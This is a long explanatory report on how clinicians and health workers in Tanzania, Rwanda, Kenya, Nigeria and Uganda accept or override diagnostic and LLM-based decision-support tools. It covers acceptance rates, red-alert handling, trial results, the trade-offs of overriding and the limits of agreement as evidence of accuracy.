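A higher acceptance rate also does not necessarily mean better care. Deleting an entry that everyone rejects raises the rate without changing any child's treatment. Changing the tool to raise acceptance can also do harm if the developers misread why clinicians reject a diagnosis. For example, clinicians might reject a severe diagnosis because there is no ambulance. If the developers conclude that its criteria are too broad and narrow them, acceptance would rise, but the next child with the same signs would get no advice to go to hospital. Retraining a machine-learning tool on users' rejections could narrow the criteria in the same way without anyone deciding to.

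One revision shows how to guard against this. The original rules used a parent's report of fever as a criterion for severe infection in young infants, and clinicians often rejected the resulting diagnosis. The developers dropped that criterion only after finding that the infants' outcomes were the same with or without reported fever. They kept measured fever as a criterion.

### Antibiotics and safety in the trials

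Clinics using ePOCT+ prescribed far fewer antibiotics in a trial by Tan, Kavishe and colleagues, which randomly assigned 40 Tanzanian clinics to the tool or to usual care. Where clinicians completed the consultation in the app, 23.2% of children got an antibiotic, compared with 70.1% under usual care. In both groups, about one child in 27 had not improved after a week or had needed an unplanned hospital admission. Nine children died in the ePOCT+ group and 11 in the usual-care group.

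The Rwandan trial found almost the same fall in antibiotic prescribing, from 70.5% to 24.5%, across 32 health centres, but Kulinkina and colleagues did not assign the centres at random. Both figures also leave out consultations that clinicians did not complete in the app. When the researchers assumed that every such child got an antibiotic, prescribing in Rwanda fell from 80.0% to 43.3%, which they think is closer to the true reduction.

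The Rwandan safety results are less clear than the Tanzanian ones. Recovery after a week was similar in both groups, but severe outcomes, mostly hospital admissions that no clinician had arranged, occurred in 0.66% of children with ePOCT+ and 0.36% without it. Kulinkina and colleagues suspect that the ePOCT+ centres already had sicker patients, because they found no significant difference when the other centres switched to the tool. The rate at those centres still rose from 0.36% to 0.58%, and the trial was too small to show whether the tool affected the risk, with an adjusted estimate ranging from a 6% reduction to nearly a threefold increase.

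Neither trial shows what the accept-or-reject option contributed, because the clinics also received extra tests, training, visits from mentors and feedback comparing their prescribing with that of other clinics. *Impact of an electronic clinical decision support algorithm (eCDSA) on antibiotic prescribing* (2026) reports that a similar tool, also used with oximetry and C-reactive protein tests, had no effect on antibiotic prescribing in a Cambodian trial where compliance with its advice was low.

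Clinicians in Rwanda also tended to override ePOCT+ in one direction, towards more antibiotics. They rarely rejected an antibiotic that it proposed, but about a quarter of the antibiotics they prescribed were ones they had added themselves. Kulinkina and colleagues think this was too many to be explained by unusual cases that the guidelines don't cover, and attribute it to habit and clinical judgement. Drug-shop sellers would also have a financial reason to add antibiotics.

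### Good advice or deference

Tanzanian clinicians' 94.1% acceptance could mean that the advice was good or that they seldom questioned it. The rate does set a limit on how many errors they can have caught. If a share $e$ of the proposed diagnoses was wrong, and clinicians rejected a share $w$ of those, then $ew$ cannot exceed the 5.9% that they rejected in total, so

$$w\le\frac{0.059}{e}$$

The study had no independent diagnosis for each child, so the share of diagnoses that were wrong, $e$, is unknown. If $e$ was 5%, the clinicians could have caught every error, but if it was 20%, they caught at most 30% of the errors.

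Some of the evidence suggests that clinicians did not simply defer to the tool. The same Tanzanian clinicians who accepted 99% of common-cold diagnoses rejected 96% of those for suspected malaria, so they were reading the list and felt free to disagree with it. But Rwandan nurses using a similar algorithm rejected diagnoses about five times as often, and the advice is unlikely to have been five times worse. The preprint attributes the gap to differences in autonomy, training and how each country introduced the tool. An acceptance rate therefore reflects the users and their workplace as well as the software. Dispensers, who have less training, might accept nearly every diagnosis even from a much worse tool.

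Clinicians can also accept the app's diagnosis because they entered answers that led to it. In a separate Tanzanian trial, *A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm* (Tan, Kavishe and colleagues, 2024), observers watched 225 consultations at ePOCT+ clinics and 225 at other clinics. *The impact of interventions to modify antibiotic use in children*, which summarises the results, reports that clinicians checked 46% of 14 important symptoms and signs in the ePOCT+ clinics, compared with 26% in the others. Despite this improvement, the ePOCT+ clinicians still skipped more than half of the checks with an observer in the room. The developers had also noticed that users nearly always answered "no" to certain questions, such as whether the child had been near somebody with tuberculosis, and asked in the interviews whether users really put these questions to the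 parents. A clinician who has already decided that a child has a cold can answer "no" to each question and then accept the app's diagnosis of a cold.

Some clinicians neither accept nor reject a diagnosis because they do not complete the consultation in the app. This happened in about a quarter of consultations at the Tanzanian ePOCT+ clinics and a quarter to a third at the Rwandan ones. Paperwork and staff shortages explain some of this, but the acceptance rate leaves out any clinician who quit the app because she disagreed with it.

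To tell whether clinicians accept the tablet's diagnoses because they are right or out of deference, researchers would need a second clinician to examine a sample of the children without seeing the tablet and record her own diagnosis. They could then count how many wrong diagnoses the first clinician accepted and how many right ones she rejected.

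## Red alerts and clinicians' responses to AI Consult in Kenya

The ePOCT+ records could not show which rejections were right. Physicians have judged this for AI Consult, a language-model tool in Kenya, but only from the notes, without examining the patients. The tool's users are clinical officers, who complete a three-year diploma and a supervised year of practice, and diagnose and prescribe without a doctor present. They work for Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in Nairobi and neighbouring Kiambu, with on-site laboratories and pharmacies.

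### How an alert reaches the clinician

Clinicians using the first version of AI Consult, which Penda introduced in February 2024, had to request advice by pressing a button in the patient's electronic record and choosing one of four prompts (Obong'o and colleagues, 2026, *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*). The longest prompt produced several paragraphs on possible diagnoses, tests and treatment.

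The second version of AI Consult, from January 2025, runs automatically (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Whenever the clinician finishes typing in one of five important fields in the record (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on, the software sends everything she has entered so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider.

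- Green means no concerns. A tick appears.
- Yellow means moderate concerns. A bell appears, and the clinician can open the message or ignore it.
- Red means a safety-critical problem. A pop-up appears, and she has to view and acknowledge it before she can continue.

A clinician who acknowledges a red alert doesn't have to change the treatment. Suppose she prescribes an antibiotic for a child with a cold and gets a red alert. If she deletes the antibiotic, the model checks the record again and will probably return yellow or green. If she keeps it, she closes the pop-up and the child goes home with the antibiotic. Penda calls this kind of visit "left in red". The published descriptions don't mention a box for her reason or a message to a senior colleague while the patient is still there, although Penda's managers can see the unresolved alert afterwards.

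Much of the design work went into deciding when the model should run. Penda first tried running it only when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. The same would happen in a drug shop if the advice arrived after the dispenser had named a medicine and a price.

Penda also had to limit the number of alerts. Early versions showed a red alert whenever part of the patient's history was missing. These alerts were justified, but a busy clinic could not act on them all, so Penda relaxed that rule while keeping red alerts for missing vital signs. Another early fault made the software run again on a half-finished field when the clinician closed an alert. It could then show a string of pop-ups about notes the clinician was still typing.

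### Harmful advice in the first version

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when clinicians still had to press a button to use AI Consult. Clinicians pressed it in 46.8% of consultations. A panel of thirty Kenyan physicians read the clinician's first notes, the model's response and the final notes. Most records were judged by only one physician, and a second physician checked a tenth of them. Penda recruited the panel, and two of the four people who set the standard answers for the panel's training worked on Penda's side of the project.

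The physicians found that 99% of the responses agreed or "mostly" agreed with local guidelines, but that 7.8% (115) contained a potentially harmful recommendation. These figures come from separate questions, so a response could count in both. For example, a response several paragraphs long could be right about tests and follow-up but recommend one unsuitable medicine. Only 14 responses fell outside the 99%, so at least 101 of the 115 must count in both figures.

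The definition of harm was also broad. Unsuitable medicines accounted for 54 of the problems, and failing to mention a critical alternative diagnosis accounted for 37. Such an omission can be dangerous without contradicting any guideline. The physicians considered 37 of the 115 responses a major concern and 78 a minor one, and one physician made ten of the major ratings. When the researchers reviewed the major cases, they found that many were judgement calls. In most, the model had failed to flag a wrong test or treatment already in the notes, rather than proposing a harmful one itself.

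The model made up information less often, in 3.4% of responses. For example, it read "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although this is normal at Nairobi's altitude. A clinical officer would spot the first error at once, but a dispenser, who may never have used an oximeter, would have more trouble spotting the second.

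In 62% of records, clinicians made no change that the physicians could trace to the model. A clinician may have agreed with the advice and acted on it without typing anything, so this figure is not an override rate. But nearly every model response added something new about managing the patient, so clinicians must have left a lot of advice unused. In 362 records, they continued with a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the model. The advice could help when clinicians used it. For example, one clinician who had diagnosed only a runny nose in a 25-year-old woman added probable iron deficiency after the model pointed to her blood count.

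The most worrying result is that clinicians seemed to follow harmful advice more readily than beneficial advice. They adopted 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations at least in part (58%), while Agweyu and colleagues report 22% for beneficial advice. The 22% appears to be the 118 records in which the advice reduced a risk, divided by the 538 in which there was a risk to reduce. Excluding the 58 records in which the model gave no helpful guidance would raise it to 25%.

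Even so, the comparison is unfair to the clinicians, because they had to change their plan to follow good advice. When the harmful "advice" was a failure to object to a bad plan, they could follow it by doing nothing. The review of the major cases suggests that this was common. The gap may therefore reflect clinicians' reluctance to revise a plan as much as any tendency to follow bad advice. Follow-up records and incident reports showed no patient harmed as a result, but such reports miss patients who recovered slowly or went elsewhere.

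### How often clinicians left a visit in red

Korom and colleagues studied the pop-up version from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians at each of 15 Nairobi clinics to use it, so 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. The paper reports a total of 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579. For clinicians without the tool, the model still ran and stored its alerts without showing them, so the researchers could compare how often each group ended a visit with a serious problem unresolved.

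A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. During the main study period, which began in March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The paper's figures for the number of visits needed to prevent one error imply that the panel found diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 50% with it and 57% without.

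Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.22 for treatment errors and 0.23 for diagnosis errors. This disagreement makes the error rates uncertain, though it should affect both groups about equally.

OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and selected the physicians. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten others at Penda. The physicians did not know which group each visit belonged to, which protects against favouritism in their ratings but not in the choice of what to measure or report. Two OpenAI models also rated the notes, and their ratings showed a larger benefit than the physicians' ratings did, with a fall in treatment errors of 19% to 22%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge one possible reason,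 which is that a language model may give higher ratings to notes on which another language model has coached the clinician.

### What coaching changed

At first, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same as those who could not see the alerts. The reduction in treatment errors during this period was only 4%, which could have been due to chance.

Penda then had respected colleagues at each clinic coach the others every week and show them cases in which an alert had improved care. Managers told each clinician her left-in-red rate and how it ranked against others', and praised those who did well. The rate fell to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% in the comparison group. Coaching wasn't the only reason for the fall, because Penda had also repaired a fault that made alerts arrive late or not at all.

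The share of visits that began with a red alert also fell, from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes. They may be right, but clinicians may also have learned what to write in the notes to avoid a red alert. Their notes grew to about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the group without the tool.

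The left-in-red rate does little to explain why an alert went unresolved. The clinician may not have seen it, may have closed it unread, or may have read it and disagreed. A resolved alert doesn't always mean she took the advice, either, because some problems disappear when she fills in the rest of the record. In the comparison group, where nobody saw the alerts, 45–50% of visits started red but only about 40% ended red.

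The final colour did have some relation to the quality of care. These are the shares of visits in which the physicians found an error, by the model's final verdict on that part of the record:

| Type of error | Left in red | Left in yellow | Left in green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

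Red alerts were useful warnings about diagnosis and treatment, but were no help with tests. The physicians judged that more than half of the diagnoses left in red contained no error, so many of the clinicians who kept them may have been right. Green is more dangerous than red for a user who relies on the tool, because a third of the treatments that ended with a green tick still contained an error.

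Ranking clinicians by their left-in-red rate penalises a clinician who correctly rejects a bad alert as much as one who closes every pop-up unread. By the end of the study, at least a tenth of the clinicians with the tool left no visits in red, and Penda's measure could not show whether they had good judgement or had stopped disagreeing with the tool. A dispenser in a drug shop would have even more reason to follow alerts they disagreed with, because the regulator might see the same ranking. A fairer measure would count only unresolved alerts that a reviewer had found to be correct.

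Satisfaction was high throughout. Clinicians gave a thumbs-up to 94.5% of the responses they rated, but they rated only one in eight. Liking the software did not always mean following it, as with the Tanzanian dispensers who praised a random tool.

### Deaths and missed warnings

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study. In three cases from the group with the tool, following its red or yellow alerts would probably have prevented or reduced the harm. In one of these, an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died. The model had repeatedly advised giving oxygen and checking the child's breathing, but early in the study alerts did not always appear and the software did not yet track who had closed them, so it is unclear whether the clinician saw any. The group without the tool had three similar cases, including the death of a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician could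 not see the alerts.

Reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. In three cases, though, the tool missed a problem, including a medicine that was unsafe in early pregnancy. An override button does not protect against a missed problem, because there is nothing on the screen to reject.

In follow-up calls about a week later, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated without it. The difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer the call. Patients who received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%). They may have been satisfied because they left with medicine, which also keeps customers coming back to drug shops.

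The study left out requests for over-the-counter medicines because clinicians seldom write notes for them. These visits most resemble a drug-shop sale, and AI Consult has little information to use when the clinician types nothing.

### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether the pop-up version improved patients' health. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, 52 to use the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two authors held stock options in Penda.

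The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, an unplanned move to a hospital or emergency department, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or referral. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%), so the unadjusted odds of failure were about 8% higher with the tool. After adjustment, the odds were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because this interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, the trial did not establish a benefit.

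The raw and adjusted results differ in direction because the researchers randomised clinicians rather than patients, and the two groups of patients ended up unevenly spread across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while Pipeline contributed 90 and 585. If patients at Zimmerman were more likely to fail treatment for reasons unrelated to the tool, those failures would count against the tool in the raw comparison. The adjusted analysis allows for differences between clinics and between clinicians.

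This can reverse a result. Suppose the tool cuts treatment failure by a quarter in two clinics, one of which has sicker patients.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics together | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall because most of its patients are in the clinic where failure is more common. The trial report does not give failure rates by clinic, so readers cannot check whether Zimmerman affected the overall result in this way.

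The adjusted figure is the better guide because the groups were so uneven, but it depends on the statistical model. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. These are not 14 separate confirmations, because their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all clinics, so many of them would be expected to agree. The tool might prevent 13 failures per 1,000 patients or cause one more. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

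Reviewers were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the records of clinicians who had the tool. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* puts this gain in its headline, rather than the lack of a clear effect on patients. But clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may come from copied text rather than the clinicians' own reasoning. Antibiotic prescribing for feverish patients did not clearly differ (76% with the tool, 79% without it).

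### A thousand red alerts

The trial's most useful evidence about overrides comes from a review of 1,000 red alerts by a panel of six Kenyan family physicians. The panel rated 91.8% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4% as neutral and 4.2% as unsafe to some degree. It judged that clinicians had followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. It considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

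The 71.6% figure covers all 1,000 decisions, including those to follow the advice, so it is not the share of overrides that were mistakes. Readers can use a flow chart in Agweyu and colleagues' report to separate complete overrides from partial ones.

| | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice safe | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Advice neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
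| Advice unsafe to some degree | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| **All alerts** | **195** | **573** | **232** | **1,000** |
| Decision justified | 180 | 86 | 18 | 284 |
| Decision unjustified | 15 | 487 | 214 | 716 |

The panel found 92% of decisions to reject the advice completely unjustified (214 of 232), the highest rate, compared with 85% of partial overrides. But partial overrides were more common and accounted for 487 of the 716 unjustified decisions, more than twice as many as complete overrides.

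A programme may need to persuade a clinician who ignores an alert that the tool is worth reading. A clinician who follows only part of an alert has already read it, so the programme should try to fix whatever stopped her from doing the rest. For example, an alert might recommend measuring a child's oxygen level, stopping an antibiotic and arranging a visit the next day. She may measure it but keep the antibiotic because the mother expects it. A log that records only "accepted" or "rejected" would not show which part she refused.

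Clinicians had some ability to tell safe advice from unsafe. They completely overrode 17 of the 42 unsafe recommendations (40%), compared with 206 of the 918 safe ones (22%). But safe advice was far more common, so only 17 of the 232 complete overrides (7%) stopped unsafe advice.

Clinicians also followed 25 of the 42 unsafe recommendations (60%) at least in part, almost the same as the 58% in the review of the button version. Over-reliance therefore seems not to have fallen, although 42 is a small number. Clinicians followed 78% of the safe recommendations at least in part, compared with an earlier 22%. But the 22% counted only records in which the advice had reduced a risk, so much of the apparent improvement may come from the newer measure being easier to meet.

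### How far to trust the panel

A judgement of "unjustified" may be too harsh, since the physicians had only the record to go on and clinicians leave many good reasons out of it. If a medicine was out of stock or the patient refused a test, and the clinician did not write this down, the decision would look careless. In the Penda and OpenAI study, one clinician complained that the tool turned red whenever they prescribed an injection, even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting everything. In such a case, a reviewer could at least see the reason in the notes.

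The panel may also have judged clinicians' decisions largely by whether the advice was safe. Clinicians followed 195 recommendations in full, of which 180 were safe and 15 were neutral or unsafe. The panel found 180 of these decisions justified and 15 unjustified. The flow chart does not show whether these were the same cases, but the match suggests that the panel more or less automatically counted following safe advice as justified. If so, it might also have judged it unjustified to reject safe advice in favour of another acceptable treatment.

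Some of the disagreement also arises because care is hard to judge from notes, as the low agreement between physicians in the earlier study shows. A more direct test would put a second clinician in the room. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used on-site physicians and laboratory tests at two Nigerian clinics. Still, the panel faulted 214 of the 232 complete overrides (92%). Even if it was wrong about half of those, 107 overrides would have been mistakes, and only a handful of the 232 could have stopped unsafe advice.

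### When overriding lowers accuracy

The following calculation is illustrative. It compares users who may override with users who accept every suggestion. Let $q$ be the share of suggestions that are wrong, $s$ the chance that a user overrides a wrong suggestion, $r$ the chance that what she does instead is right, and $f$ the chance that she overrides a right suggestion. Overriding then changes the share of correct decisions by

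$$q\,s\,r-(1-q)\,f$$

The first term counts the errors the user corrects, and the second counts the correct suggestions she overrides. Suppose the software is wrong 10% of the time, the user catches half of its errors, and 60% of her replacements are right. Among 1,000 suggestions, 100 are wrong, and she overrides 50 of those and gets 30 right. If she also overrides 10% of the 900 correct suggestions, she replaces 90 correct answers with wrong ones, and accuracy falls by 6 percentage points. If she overrides only 2% of them, she loses 18 correct answers, and accuracy rises by 1.2 points. The gains and losses are equal when she overrides about 3.3% of correct suggestions.

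These numbers rest on the assumptions that every suggestion is either right or wrong, that users follow it completely or not at all, and that anyone who rejects right advice makes a wrong decision. The last assumption is too pessimistic where two treatments would both work. Another assumption is that all errors are equally serious. In the first example, overriding would still be worthwhile if each error it corrected were more than three times as harmful as each error it caused. That could be true if users mostly rejected dangerous doses and otherwise skipped advice about follow-up visits.

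The trial's figures allow the same comparison if we leave out neutral advice and partial overrides and treat "safe" as right and "unsafe" as wrong. Complete overrides stopped 17 unsafe recommendations and discarded 206 safe ones. Even if every replacement for unsafe advice was right, the overrides would have broken even only if stopping an unsafe recommendation prevented, on average, about 12 times as much harm as following a discarded safe one would have. This crude estimate suggests that clinical officers at a well-run clinic would have done better to reject far fewer alerts.

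For users with less training, the result depends on whether the software checks their plan or proposes its own diagnosis. AI Consult checks a plan the clinician has already made, so if the alert is wrong, her original plan may well be right and $r$ could be high. When software proposes a diagnosis, a user who rejects it has to find the right one herself. If dispensers did this no better than in the Tanzanian experiment, where 31% of their first answers were right, overriding would do more harm than good once they rejected more than about 1.7% of right suggestions, or one in 58. They would probably also catch fewer wrong suggestions, which would lower this limit further.

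Forcing a dispenser to accept every suggestion would be a poor rule, because it would make her act on advice she could see was dangerous. She could instead report her doubts to a better-trained supervisor, who would decide. Suppose the supervisor is right 90% of the time, whether or not the software was, and the dispenser doubts half of the wrong suggestions and 10% of the right ones, as in the first example. In every 1,000 suggestions, the supervisor would correct 45 errors and introduce nine, so accuracy would rise by 3.6 percentage points instead of falling by 6. The supervisor would have to take 140 calls, 90 of them about correct advice.

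## Supervisor and physician review for community health workers

The supervisor in the last calculation answered every call and was right 90% of the time. Most community health programmes have no such supervisor, so they have tried other kinds of review, such as a doctor who reads the conversation an hour later or a vote among nurse-midwives. The health workers in these programmes range from Nigerian community health extension workers, who hold a three-year diploma and often treat patients without a doctor present, to village health workers with a few weeks of training. Unlike dispensers, they don't earn their living by selling medicines.

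### Two plans for every patient in Kano

The best check on a health worker's response to AI advice comes from two private clinics in Kano, northern Nigeria. Abaluck and colleagues studied 660 patient visits there between January and May 2025, with 21 community health extension workers and eight physicians. Each visit followed the same sequence:

1. The health worker questioned and examined the patient, then wrote a first plan with a provisional diagnosis, tests and medicines.
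2. A language model read the plan and returned written feedback.
3. The health worker revised the plan or left it alone.
4. A physician examined the same patient, wrote an independent plan and treated the patient.
5. Research staff offered tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection to patients with matching symptoms.
6. With the results in hand, the physician rated the health worker's two plans, labelled A and B in random order.

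Neither of the health worker's plans affected the patient's care. This kept patients safe, but it also removed the pressures of ordinary work, since no patient could demand a medicine and the clinic earned nothing from the plans. The model was a September 2024 version of OpenAI's o1-mini, according to the study's registry entry, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck et al., 2026). Newer models may give better advice, so the study is a better guide to how health workers handle a second opinion than to what AI can now do.

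After receiving the feedback, health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, the diagnoses for 41% and the tests for 33%, but the physicians saw little improvement. Their ratings cover only the 491 visits after 25 February, because until then a software fault had always presented the first plan as plan A. The physicians found an error in 64% of first plans. The rate for revised plans was only about one percentage point lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell from about 38% to 36%, while useless tests rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients. For 51% of patients, the physician expected equal harm from both plans, and in the remaining cases the physicians favored the first and revised plans almost equally often.

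The laboratory results were mixed too. The study took place in the dry season, when only 2.6% of patients had malaria, but the health workers' first plans called for a malaria test in 54% of cases, compared with 24% in the physicians' plans. After the feedback, the health workers dropped 31 malaria tests, one of which was positive. They also added 27 anaemia tests and 15 urine tests, with one positive result in each group. In the positive malaria case, the model's advice was to make sure the test was positive before treating, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the medicine.

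### Which advice the health workers followed

The model suggested 3.8 changes per patient, and the health workers followed 34% of them. Abaluck and colleagues used another model, GPT-5, to sort the suggestions by whether they would move the plan closer to the physician's or further away. By this measure, 53% were helpful and 35% unhelpful, with no clear direction for the rest. Dividing the suggestions that health workers followed by those the model made gives these rates:

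| Subject of the suggestion | Helpful suggestions followed | Unhelpful suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All suggestions | 37% | 34% |

The health workers were better at telling good suggestions from bad ones on prescriptions and advice to patients than the small overall gap in the last row indicates. The gap is small partly because more than a third of the helpful suggestions concerned the patient's history or examination. Health workers seldom acted on these, perhaps because it meant going back to the patient.

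Letting health workers reject the model's suggestions seems to have helped with prescriptions. For every 100 patients, following all the suggestions would have moved prescriptions towards the physicians' 49 times and away from them 43 times, a net gain of six. By choosing among the suggestions, the health workers moved closer 25 times and further away 15 times, a net gain of ten. On tests, more of the advice was unhelpful than helpful, and the health workers would have done better to ignore all of it. In these counts, the physician's plan is assumed to be correct and a trivial suggestion has the same weight as a vital one, so patients may have been no better off despite the net gain of ten.

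Health workers reported an AI error to the researchers after 0.5% of visits, or about three of 642, and said after 95% of visits that the AI had helped them provide better care. When they left the study, however, 10 of 18 said the feedback had contained errors. Abaluck and colleagues think there may have been few error reports because reporting an error during a visit meant writing an explanation. A supervisor who relied on the error reports would have concluded that the model was nearly perfect.

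### Reviewers who never met the patient

For 59 patients, academic physicians in Kano also judged the two plans from the written record, with two reviewers for each patient. They clearly preferred the revised plans. They found errors in 63% of the first plans, and 16 percentage points fewer after the AI feedback. The physicians who had examined the same patients found a fall of only 4 points, which could be due to chance. The 59 cases were not typical, because the researchers picked patients whose first plan looked especially harmful or whose two plans differed sharply in quality.

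Much of the disagreement seems to have concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model's feedback changed how health workers planned to treat them, and the academic physicians rated these changes more highly than the clinic's physicians did. The academics may have better understood the long-term risks, but the clinic's physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that they would keep up the treatment. The study has no later blood pressure readings to show which group was right.

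Health workers' written work often looks better when they use AI. In Moosa, Malumi and colleagues' *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, clinicians and patients rated answers higher when the 36 Nigerian doctors, nurses and community health workers in the study had written them with ChatGPT. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult also found better plans in the records, but no clear benefit to patients.

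A remote supervisor knows only what the health worker noticed and passed on, and so resembles the academic reviewers more than the physician in the room. Better notes would solve only part of the problem. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the physician's observations together with the health worker's plan, its suggestions about tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that led away from the physician's plan.

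### A phone assistant with transcripts reviewed within the hour

Many Nigerian health extension workers have no smartphone or internet connection. *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (PATH, 2025) describes an assistant they can reach from a basic phone. PATH, a global health non-profit, built the trial with Viamo, a Canadian voice-services company. Patient recruitment began in June 2025, with plans for 100 health workers in Kano and Oyo states and about 3,000 patient encounters.

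The health worker dials a toll-free number, asks a question aloud and hears a spoken answer. Viamo's public service for basic phones probably works similarly. *Viamo launches offline AI assistant for basic phones* (Okeke, 2025) describes how it converts speech to text, passes the text to a language model along with country-specific content, and reads the reply aloud. The Nigerian assistant used GPT-4.

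Medical experts review the transcript within an hour. If they find dangerous advice, one of them calls the health worker, who then follows a protocol for reaching the patient and correcting the diagnosis and treatment. This review catches confident mistakes that the model didn't flag and the health worker didn't notice. But if the assistant recommends the wrong dose, the patient may have gone home and taken the first tablets before the correction comes. For many illnesses that is still soon enough to fix the mistake, but an hour is too long for a child who is convulsing.

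The launch announcement describes no separate route for emergencies and no way for the assistant to hand over a call when its answer is uncertain. If a health worker sees a danger sign, referring the patient before phoning would therefore be safer.

PATH saw the assistant as a possible replacement for physicians on the phone. PATH's *CHEWA* (2025), a summary of the study, cites earlier research in southern Nigeria in which health extension workers did well with telephone access to a physician, and notes that such a service needs continuous staffing. The trial also needs staff, to read transcripts. If an expert takes five minutes to read each one, 3,000 transcripts take 250 hours, which is manageable for a trial. If 10,000 health workers each called once a day, the reading would occupy about 100 people full-time.

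PATH does not appear to have published the trial's results. In its learning agenda on decision support, also from 2025, PATH reports that health workers in the pilot could use the assistant effectively only after structured training and with continuous supervision. The developers simplified the menus and let the assistant remember earlier parts of a conversation. PATH lists clinical reliability and slow responses among continuing concerns.

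### Why agreement in Uganda does not prove accuracy

Uganda's village health teams are volunteers who treat and refer people in their own communities. For four months, a pilot in four districts (Mpigi, Moyo, Buikwe and Lira) compared their judgements of feverish patients with an AI's, without showing them the AI's readings. Whitehead (2026), in *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers*, reports very high agreement but gives no percentage or number of cases.

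Hiding the AI's readings was a good choice because it kept the volunteers from copying them. But agreement between the volunteers and the AI is still weak evidence that either was right. Suppose 50 of 1,000 feverish patients have malaria, and the volunteer and the AI both call every case negative. They would agree every time and be right 95% of the time, but they would miss every patient with malaria.

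Agreement does limit how far apart the two can be. In a yes-or-no decision, every case that only one of them gets right is also a case on which they disagree. If they agree in a share $A$ of cases, the AI is right in a share $a$ and the volunteer in a share $v$, then

$$|a-v|\le 1-A$$

If the AI and the volunteer agree in 95% of cases, the AI's accuracy is within five percentage points of the volunteer's. That is reassuring if volunteers are right 97% of the time, but if they are right 70% of the time, the AI is right at most 75% of the time.

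A third person therefore has to judge some cases, ideally with a laboratory test or an examination rather than the volunteer's notes. With 1,000 cases and 95% agreement, a programme could check the 50 disagreements and a random 100 of the 950 agreements. Checking the disagreements would show which side makes more mistakes, and checking the random sample would estimate how often both make the same mistake.

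In the next phase, the volunteers will see the AI's reading. Agreement may well rise, but part of the rise could come from volunteers deferring to the AI, so agreement in this phase would be weaker evidence than in the first. Whitehead also mentions gaps in supervision, which would make deference harder to spot.

### Fewer referrals in Rwanda

A fall in referrals is just as hard to interpret without knowing what happened to the patients. Rwanda has tested a rule-based screening tool for malaria, tuberculosis, pneumonia and diarrhoea on community health workers' phones. Ngabonziza, Suleiman and colleagues report in *Implementation and evaluation of a community health workers-led digital integrated diseases screening* that 600 health workers in five districts screened 3,060 people between April and July 2024 and referred 44.9% of them, compared with 59.2% in the paper records for the same months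 of 2023.

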